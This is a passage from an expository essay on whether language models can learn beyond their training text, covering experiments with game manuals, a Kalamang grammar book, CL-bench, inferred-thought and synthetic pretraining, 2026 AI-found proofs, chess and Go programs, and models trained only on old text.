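| Version of the program | Games won |
|---|---|
| No manual | 26.1% |
| Manual with its words shuffled | 40.3% |
| Manual, but no grammatical analysis to help label words | 39.6% |
| Manual, but no starting vocabulary | 49.0% |
| Manual | 53.7% |

With the shuffled manual, the program had a network of the same size but no meaningful sentences to read. About half of the improvement from 26.1% to 53.7% therefore seems to have come from the larger network.

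The other half depended partly on an analysis of each sentence's grammar, which another program supplied. Without this analysis, the real manual was no more useful than the shuffled one, although a version that skipped the labelling altogether won 46.7%. Vocabulary mattered less. The program began with 135 words that appeared both in the manual and as labels in the game, but removing this head start lowered its win rate by an amount that could be due to chance. So a reader can start with almost no word meanings and still benefit from a book, at least if it can try out moves and see what happens, which a text-only model cannot do.

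Later systems had much more knowledge before reading a manual. *Read and Reap the Rewards* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2023) used two language models to read the manuals of Atari video games. One extracted answers to questions such as what happens when the player hits a ghost. The other used these answers to judge whether a player who wants to win should hit a ghost. A reinforcement learning program then gained or lost five points each time it touched a ghost, depending on that judgment.

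The models sometimes had to infer what the manual left out. The manual for a skiing game never states that hitting a tree worsens the final result. It states that the aim is to finish as fast as possible and mentions elsewhere that skiers lose time when they hit an obstacle.

When the game-playing programs received their score only at the end of each game, this advice helped a lot. It raised the score of one of them, Agent57, from 708 to 1,000 in Ms. Pac-Man and from 2 to 38 in Breakout. With normal scoring, it sped up learning but did not improve the final scores. It is unclear how much of the benefit came from the manuals. A few lines from Wikipedia worked as well as the two-page manuals, and a model trained on other text about Pac-Man might have learned from it to avoid ghosts. For three of the four games, the researchers also supplied the positions of the objects on the screen.

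Wu, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2023), in *SPRING*, chose a game that was too new for GPT-4 to have read about. In Crafter, players gather materials, make tools and try to stay alive. Instead of a manual, GPT-4 got the academic paper that introduced the game. It picked out the relevant paragraphs and summarised the rules, then answered nine fixed questions before every move, such as which actions were possible and which goal was most urgent. A separate program described the screen in words. Players get one point for each of 22 achievements, with small adjustments for health:

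| Player | Average reward |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 without the paper | 0.5 |
| Random moves | 2.1 |
| GPT-3.5 with the paper | 3.3 |
| GPT-4 with only the list of actions and their requirements | 8.2 |
| DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning program, after a million steps of practice | 11.7 |
| GPT-4 with the paper | 12.3 |
| Human experts | 14.3 |

GPT-4 clearly learned from the paper, but it also had a lot of relevant background knowledge. Crafter imitates Minecraft, which players have written about extensively, so GPT-4 had presumably already learned what a pickaxe is for. GPT-3.5 got far less from the same paper, which Wu and colleagues attribute mainly to its difficulty in following the detailed questions. If they are right, GPT-3.5 lacked skill more than background knowledge.

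According to *SmartPlay* (2023), the rules extracted from the paper also omit the requirements of two pieces of wood for a crafting table and eight stones for a furnace. In another test, the researchers deleted the rule that a player must stand near a table to make a wooden pickaxe. GPT-4's reward fell to 9.4, but after several failures it worked out the missing rule by trying things in the game, not by inferring it from the rest of the text.

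Prior knowledge can also mislead. In *Mars*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2024) changed Crafter's rules so that, for example, cows might attack or mining stone might produce diamonds. Every method they tried did worse in the changed worlds. Misleading common sense could explain this for the language models, but not for the reinforcement learning programs, which trained from scratch in each world. The new worlds were therefore probably harder in other ways too.

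### A language from one grammar book

A stricter test needs a subject that models have read almost nothing about. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues chose Kalamang, a language spoken by fewer than 200 people in Indonesia. They gave language models a grammar book in English, a word list and some translated sentences, and asked them to translate new sentences. They scored each translation from 0 to 100 by how closely its sequences of letters matched those in a correct translation. The models' best scores were 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang, while a person who learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0.

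Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, point out that each test had only 50 short, easy sentences and that the person may have learned from some of them along the way. Their main question was which part of the book had helped the models. They separated its example sentences and translations, less than a fifth of the text, from its explanations of the grammar. Then they gave different parts to Gemini 1.5 Flash and scored it with a version of the same measure that also counts word order:

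| What the model received | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Word list only | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The model translated into English as well with only the book's examples as with the whole book. When translating into Kalamang, it scored 3.6 points higher with the whole book, but this lead shrank to 0.7 points when Aycock and colleagues tidied up the examples and included word-by-word translations. The book's explanations alone helped somewhat, perhaps because they mention many Kalamang words, but a plain word list helped more. Across all the materials the researchers tried, the share of the test sentences' words that appeared in the material predicted the score well.

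The model therefore seems to have used the book mostly as a phrasebook. A student might have done the same, since the book was written to describe the language to linguists, not to teach it. On tasks closer to a linguist's work, such as labelling the parts of each word, adding a long list of the grammatical features of Kalamang and English to the examples slightly improved the model's results.

Newer models make better use of rules. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) reports that current models can translate by following a formal grammar, especially when the grammar is small and the sentences are short. Differences in word order hardly mattered, but an unfamiliar script lowered scores sharply. A formal grammar is easier to learn from in one respect, because it states each rule precisely, while an ordinary grammar book leaves readers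 to fill in a good deal.

All of these models could already read English, so the tests show how much of a new language a reader can learn from a grammar book when it already has another language and a great deal of general knowledge. They don't show that anyone could learn a first language this way.

### Documents about invented worlds

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CL-bench*, a test from the Chinese company Tencent and Fudan University, extended the idea to 500 sets of documents. The subjects include the laws of a fictional country, the rules of new games and the operation of a fleet of delivery drones. Experts invented the material, altered real facts or picked subjects so new or obscure that models were unlikely to know them. Without the documents, a model solved less than 1% of the tasks. With them, ten leading models from 2025 solved 17.2% on average:

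| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 17.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.2% |

The scores are low partly because the marking is strict. Each task has about 17 criteria on average, and an answer has to meet all of them. A model that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, would solve only about a quarter of the tasks. Failures probably cluster, so GPT-5.1 may have met fewer than 92% of the criteria, but it must have understood far more than a quarter of what it read.

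Most of the mistakes also had little to do with background knowledge. In one task, a user who wanted an urgent drone delivery demanded a function that would skip the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly replied that no such function existed, but its plan left out the airspace request that the documents required and the drone's number, which the user had supplied. Dou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 had ignored relevant material in 55% of its failures and misapplied it in 62% (some failures counted as both). *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) examined about 17,500 requirements from these tasks. It traced 95.5% of them to the task or the documents and found only 0.4% that a reader couldn't derive from the documents.

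CL-bench therefore mainly tests whether a model can use what a document states. Its experts took care to include everything a solver would need, which ordinary writers don't do. Its hardest category is the most relevant to background knowledge, because the model has to work out the underlying rules from data or a simulated environment in the documents. GPT-5.1 solved 18.1% of those tasks, compared with over 40% of the tasks that involved applying written regulations.

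Epoch AI's *CL-bench Life* describes a companion test that replaces well-organised reference material with everyday messages, fragmentary notes and records of what people did.

### Writing down what the author left out

If a text is hard to learn from because its writer left so much out, a model could try to put the missing parts back before training on it. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, tested this with web pages about mathematics:

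1. They split each page into passages of about eight sentences.
2. They had GPT-4o mini write out the background knowledge and reasoning that could have led the author from the earlier text to each passage. One page told readers to centre their data before a statistical calculation, and the added thoughts explained why skipping this step would give misleading results.
3. They trained a small model, with 1.1 billion parameters, on the pages and the thoughts together. Half the time the thoughts came before the passage, so the model learned to use them to predict the text. Otherwise they came after it, so the model learned to infer thoughts from text.
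4. At test time, the model wrote out its own thoughts before answering.

The researchers compared this with other ways of using the same amount of training, 8 billion tokens. The tests were MATH, a set of competition problems, and GSM8K, a set of school word problems:

| Training material | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 480 million tokens of web pages, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| 8 billion tokens of web pages, without repeats | 11.2% | 13.3% |
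| The 480 million tokens, paraphrased with reasoning added | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| The 480 million tokens with inferred thoughts | 25.4% | 33.6% |

Adding the thoughts thus helped more than adding 16 times as much ordinary text. But GPT-4o mini is a much stronger model and had already learned the mathematics that the writers took for granted. The small model may have learned that mathematics from GPT-4o mini instead of recovering it from the pages.

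A second experiment reduced this problem. After a start on 240 million tokens with GPT-4o mini's thoughts, the small model wrote its own thoughts for 1.9 billion tokens of other pages. It wrote four candidates for each passage, and the training program then chose one at random, with the odds weighted by

$$w = \frac{p(Z)\,p(X \mid Z)}{q(Z \mid X)}$$

Here $p(Z)$ is how likely the thought $Z$ is in that context, $p(X \mid Z)$ is how well $Z$ predicts the passage $X$, and $q(Z \mid X)$ is how likely the model was to propose $Z$. Dividing by $q$ keeps a thought from scoring highly just because the model proposes it often.

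Suppose the passage is "The cup felt hot", and the candidates include "The kettle had just boiled" and "The cup was blue". As invented numbers, say both candidates have a $p(Z)$ of 0.1 and a $q$ of 0.2, but the passage has a probability of 0.8 given the first and only 0.3 given the second. Their weights are then 0.4 and 0.15, so the program would be nearly three times as likely to choose the sentence about the kettle, without being told that boiled water is hot.

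The researchers then retrained the original small model on the pages with the chosen thoughts, used the retrained model to write better thoughts, and repeated this. The process is another form of expectation–maximisation, the method that separated the two kinds of pen. Scores on MATH rose for three rounds and stayed above those of models given the same amount of training on the plain pages. Generating more candidate thoughts for each passage also helped.

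This is the most direct evidence in these experiments that a model can use its own guesses about unstated material to learn more from text. The model still needed GPT-4o mini to get started, and the pages were nearly all mathematics, where a missing step often follows from what is on the page. Everyday facts may be harder to recover this way. Scores on GSM8K also fell over the rounds when the model was given only a few worked examples, perhaps because so much mathematical text had made it worse at understanding ordinary language. The drop disappeared after further training on similar problems.

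### Restating a small set of documents

A model may also fail to learn a fact that a text states outright but only once. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) tested a remedy on a collection of documents with 1.3 million tokens, a tiny amount for pretraining. The method, EntiGraph, has a language model list the people, places, ideas and other things that each document mentions, then write new passages about how they are related in the document. GPT-4 produced 455 million tokens in this way, about 350 times the original length. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on the new passages and tested it on questions about the documents.

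Accuracy rose by about the same amount each time the quantity of restated text doubled. By the end, the model had improved 80% as much as it would have with the documents at hand during the test, according to *Continually self-improving AI* (2026). Repeatedly rephrasing the documents worked much less well because the versions were too similar. Seeing how each fact relates to many others seems to matter more than seeing it reworded.

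GPT-4 may have added some knowledge, as GPT-4o mini may have done with the mathematics pages. Even so, the result suggests another reason why models miss things in their training data. Some facts appear in only one or two documents, whereas the heat of a boiled kettle affects what people write in many contexts. A model may fail to learn a rare fact even though a careful human reader would pick it up at once.

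## Whether systems have gone beyond the text they learned from

Restating documents and filling in their missing steps helps a model learn what its text contains or implies. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems proved a series of theorems that no text contained, including one that contradicted a common working assumption among experts. These proofs are evidence against the ceiling claim, according to which a model could never learn more than its text contains or implies.

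### Three theorems that nobody had written down

A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions such as "Ann comes, or Bob comes, or Carla stays at home", each with three parts joined by "or". The task is to decide whether the variables, such as whether Ann comes, can be set to true or false so that every condition holds. Trying every combination takes $2^n$ steps for $n$ variables, which is about $10^{30}$ steps for 100 variables. Faster methods existed, but since 1999 many computer scientists had worked on the assumption that the time needed grows at least as fast as $2^{cn}$ for some fixed $c$ above zero. They called this the exponential-time hypothesis and used it to argue that many other problems are hard.

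In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the hypothesis, and so did Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's algorithm takes about $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ steps. The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than $n$. Ignoring constants, it is about $0.71n$ for a million variables and still $0.36n$ for $10^{100}$ variables. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow writes that he expects the method will never beat the programs people already use for such problems. Still, a model that only repeated the literature would have kept treating the hypothesis as probably true.

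An internal Claude model found the core of Anthropic's algorithm on October 16 with no human input. It wrote 14 million tokens in the process, roughly the length of a hundred long novels. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation.

The November result concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. If the top row is $a, b$ and the bottom row is $c, d$, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. For larger tables, both are sums of many products, about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ for a table with 20 rows. The determinant has a shortcut that avoids most of this work. In the late 1970s, Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut, a conjecture known as VP ≠ VNP.

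Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs on the same day. Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent of an $n \times n$ table by addition and multiplication takes at least $2^{\Omega((\log n)^{4/3})}$ operations, which eventually exceeds any fixed power of $n$. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (Zhang Jiaxin, 2026) reports that Claude also wrote the paper and translated the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

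Mathematicians had spent years on a plan to separate the permanent from the determinant using algebraic geometry. Anthropic's proof uses essentially no algebraic geometry, as Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). It divides the problem into two cases and ends one of them with a *diagonalization*, which means building something that differs from every item on a list. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls diagonalization "the oldest trick in the book". So at least some of the proof's ingredients were already in print, though nobody had combined them this way.

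Other proofs contain stranger material. In October OpenAI released a proof of the unique games conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years, describes part of OpenAI's proof in Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) as "a completely new bizarre code" built by a "crazy recursive construction".

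The third result is a mathematical counterexample that an internal Claude model found and Anthropic published in December. When a globe spins, almost every point moves, but the axis stays where it is. Similarly, in any complex space with a finite number of dimensions greater than one, every linear rule for moving the points leaves the points of some smaller flat piece within that piece. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether this is also true of Hilbert space, a standard kind of infinite-dimensional space. The counterexample is a linear rule on Hilbert space that has no such piece.

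Mathematicians already had counterexamples for a broader class of spaces, so there was a particular danger that the published solution answered a slightly different question. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) confirmed that the formal statement was about Hilbert space and ran the proof through three separate checking programs.

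A smaller result provides the best description of how such a system searches. The Riemann hypothesis is about where a certain function equals zero, and mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of these zeros fit the hypothesis. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude raised this figure to 67.2%, drawing on decades of earlier research. An employee who isn't a mathematician had asked it to attempt the full hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and all of them failed. Asked to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran 2,400 commands on a computer. Anthropic says the two sessions took 31 million tokens. Most attempts at open problems still fail. OpenAI's October release contained solutions to 372 problems, under 10% of those the AI had been given, according to Computational Complexity's *Open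 No More* (2026).

### What a theorem can show about the ceiling

These results refute the ceiling claim if it means that a system can't know anything that no writer knew. They don't refute the more charitable version, that a system can know only what follows from the text, because the theorems follow from axioms and definitions in ordinary textbooks. But that version is hardly a ceiling in mathematics, since it leaves room for a system to prove theorems that generations of experts could not.

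The results also don't show what text alone can teach, since the companies' public models learned from more than text and there is no reason to think the unreleased ones are different. The same problem applies to another November result that Aaronson mentions, a faster method for finding the shortest network that connects a set of points. The paper credits the main ideas to GPT-6.2 Astra. Tools also matter, because when Claude runs a command and reads the output, it gets information that was not in its training data.

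Mathematics is also an unusually favourable subject. Its writers state their premises, and a program such as Lean can reject bad proofs, so a system can make millions of mistakes and keep only the proofs that pass. No comparable program can check whether a polite guest refuses the first offer of tea, so a model that has this wrong may continue to have it wrong.

### Combining what people know and averaging out their mistakes

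A system can go beyond the writers of its text by combining findings that none of them had connected, which requires neither a checker nor practice. In the 1980s the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that medical papers on fish oil reported that it makes blood less viscous, while other papers linked viscous blood to Raynaud's syndrome, in which fingers go cold and numb. The two groups of researchers hardly cited each other. Swanson suggested in 1986 that fish oil might help, and a small trial published in 1989 found that it did help people with one form of the condition. The hypothesis came from published papers, but testing it still required a trial. A model that has read far more than any person has many more opportunities to make such connections.

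A model can also outperform every individual it learned from by cancelling out their errors. In *Transcendence* (2024), Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained small language models on written records of chess games by players below a certain rating. The models then chose their moves at a low *temperature*, a setting that exaggerates differences in probability. Temperature $\tau$ changes a move's probability $p$ to a weight of $p^{1/\tau}$, and the program then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

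Suppose that in some position 40% of weak players find the best move, and the rest divide equally among six different mistakes. A model that copies them exactly plays the best move 40% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the weights are 0.16 for the best move and 0.01 for each mistake, so the model plays the best move 73% of the time. At temperatures close to zero, it almost always plays the best move, which makes it more reliable than any player in the data.

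The model trained on players rated up to 1000 reached about 1500. By the usual rating formula, it would score about 95% against the strongest players it had learned from. The model trained on players up to 1300 also reached about 1500, but the one trained on players up to 1500 did not clearly exceed that rating. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety in its training data.

This is a clear case of a model surpassing the people who produced its text, without pictures or reinforcement learning. However, the model can only overcome mistakes that differ from player to player. If half the players fall into the same trap and 40% find the best move, sampling at a low temperature makes the model fall into the trap every time. Averaging over more writers won't correct reporting bias either, because nearly all of them mention murders and leave out breathing.

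### Learning Go with and without people

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how the Go program AlphaGo was trained. A network first learned from about 30 million positions in games between strong human players, until it could predict their moves 57% of the time. It then played against versions of itself and adjusted to win more often. During a game, AlphaGo also searched ahead through possible continuations. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one.

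*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, cites AlphaGo as direct evidence that a student can exceed its teachers. AlphaGo did surpass the people whose games it learned from, but it also relied on practice against itself and on search, so its victory doesn't show that the human games were enough to surpass them.

Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and started from the rules and random play. For each position, its network produced a set of promising moves and an estimate of who would win, and a search used these to find a better move. The training program then adjusted the network to match the search's choices and the game's final result, which improved later searches. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated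 Lee.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) made a more controlled comparison in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*. They trained a similar network to predict the moves of human professionals. It predicted those moves better than the self-taught network did, but it played worse. A language model can likewise closely match what people would write without doing well at the task itself. Search mattered as much as practice. The final AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with search, while its network alone had a rating of 3,055. With that gap, the network alone would almost never win a game against the full system.

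Go programs can do this because the rules determine exactly what follows each move and who has won. In mathematics, a proof checker provides something close to this. In other subjects, search helps where people know the method but can't carry it through. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, the physicist von Hippel (2026) challenged AI companies to do a particle physics calculation he had chosen for its computational difficulty, and Claude finished it within about a month.

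### Models that have read only old books

In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI trained on texts from before 1601 that has to predict each position of Mars in the astronomer Tycho Brahe's journal. An AI that had worked out the laws of planetary motion, which Brahe never found, would predict his entries better, so training would favour it. But as with the model trained on simulated orbits, accurate predictions wouldn't show that the AI had found the laws.

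Training a model only on text from before a certain date would be the clearest test of whether a system can go beyond its sources, because its conclusions could be checked against what people discovered later. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

Researchers have started to build such models, mostly for other purposes. *History LLMs* (Göttlich et al., 2025) describes Ranke-4B, a family of models with 4 billion parameters, each trained on 80 billion tokens of text from before a certain year. The model with the earliest cutoff, 1913, made up a German philosopher when asked who Adolf Hitler was. This suggests that later text didn't leak into its training data, though one invented answer can't rule out leaks.

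Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a larger model, with 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, they tested it on computer programming, which barely existed as an idea at the time. Given a few examples in Python, a language from 1991, the model could write some very simple programs. In one case, it was given a function that encoded a message by shifting letters, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus to a minus. That requires some grasp of what it means to undo an operation, but it is very far from inventing computer science.

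The boldest attempt is Michael Hla's *Machina Mirabilis* (2026), which used a model trained on text from before 1900. When Hla described the results of famous later experiments, the model sometimes suggested that light comes in discrete amounts of energy, or that gravity and acceleration are equivalent in a small region, but most of its reasoning was poor. Hla also supplied a good part of the discovery by choosing which experiments to describe, since physicists in 1900 did not know which few would turn out to matter.

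The main reason to doubt any success is that later knowledge may have leaked into the training data. Libraries misdate books, and a scan of a Victorian novel may include a modern introduction. Levine and colleagues filtered their data to remove such material, yet their model still had some knowledge of the Second World War. Later stages of training can leak more. Hla used a modern language model to judge answers during reinforcement learning, so the judge's knowledge of physics could have guided the model being trained towards the right ideas.

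Failures are also hard to interpret, because these models are small and learned from far less text than the leading commercial models, and much of that text comes from scanned pages full of errors. The results so far therefore leave the question open, but the method could answer it. It would be convincing if a large model trained on a carefully checked library reached a later discovery without leading questions. Preferably, the discovery would depend on evidence already in print, as Mercury's odd orbit was long before 1911. If it needed an observation that nobody had made, the model could at best have proposed it.

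### The case for learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that learning from human data is approaching its limits in mathematics, programming and science. They want systems that act over long periods and learn from the consequences. They would score these systems on measurements, such as a heart rate or an exam result, rather than on a person's opinion of whether an action looks sensible, because a person may mark down a good idea they don't understand.

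They also argue from history that a system that only reads might stay with the views of its own time. A system trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago would have reasoned like Newton. People got from one view to the next by making predictions about the world and finding some of them wrong.

The 3-SAT result is a counterexample in mathematics, where a system overturned an assumption of its time. Its training may well have followed the method that Silver and Sutton recommend. In other subjects, Silver and Sutton are probably right about the untried drug, whose effects can't be settled by reading. But a system can also learn from the many experiments other people have written about, and the fish oil papers contained a useful idea that no one had taken from them.

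Alaswad and colleagues raise a related objection. They argue that language models learn from a fixed body of text how likely $Y$ is when $X$ is observed, $P(Y \mid X)$, while planning requires knowing how likely $Y$ is when someone makes $X$ happen, $P(Y \mid do(X))$. For example, when the kettle is on in a home, somebody is usually in. Switching the kettle on by remote control won't bring anyone home, so the probability that someone is in is lower after that intervention. This limit is less serious because text records some interventions. In recipes, repair manuals and medical trials, people did something and wrote down what happened. A reader can learn from those interventions but can't choose which one to try next.

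Later work has undermined another of their arguments. They write that if a model gets each token right with probability $p$, its chance of staying on a valid line of reasoning for $n$ tokens falls as $p^n$. By this formula, a model that made only one mistake per million tokens would succeed in a run of 14 million tokens, the length of Claude's search for the 3-SAT algorithm, about once in 1.2 million attempts. But the formula assumes that a model never recovers from an error, and a system that can test its work can discard a bad idea and try another.

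Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, doubts that text is the right starting point. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, describe his proposal to build AI around an internal model of its surroundings, which would fill in what the system can't see and predict the results of possible actions. The model would predict an abstract summary of the next scene instead of every detail. On this view, language models work with limited, symbolic input and lack a grounded understanding of the physical world. The cognitive scientist Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, likewise argues that intelligence involves far more than language, and cites young children as evidence.

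Neither argument implies a limit on theorem proving, and the proofs of 2026 do little to rebut them. Zidan and colleagues connect the disagreement to Moravec's paradox, the observation that chess and other tasks people find intellectually demanding have been easier for machines than the movements people make without thinking.

### Robots and unwritten know-how

Movement is where one would expect text to leave out most. A recipe writer can say "until smooth" because the reader has hands.

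Experiments with robots suggest that written knowledge helps a machine decide what to do much more than how to do it. In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) took models trained on text and pictures from the web and trained them further on recordings of a robot arm at work. The robot succeeded at 62% of tasks in unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for an earlier system that lacked the web training. When asked for something that could serve as a hammer, it picked a rock. It could apply the motions in the robot recordings to new objects and requests, but the web training gave it no new motions.

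Video can supply some of what is missing. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran and colleagues (2025) trained a model along the lines LeCun proposed, first on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. The model could then plan how a robot arm should pick up and put down objects in laboratories it had no recordings from. The small amount of robot data connected actions to a picture of the world that the model had mostly learned already, much as the twenty labelled grids let GPT-3 attach its direction words to a map.

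That picture came from watching, though, and grasping a cup is one of the simplest things a hand does. A camera records how dough looks while someone kneads it, but not how hard the person presses or how the dough resists.
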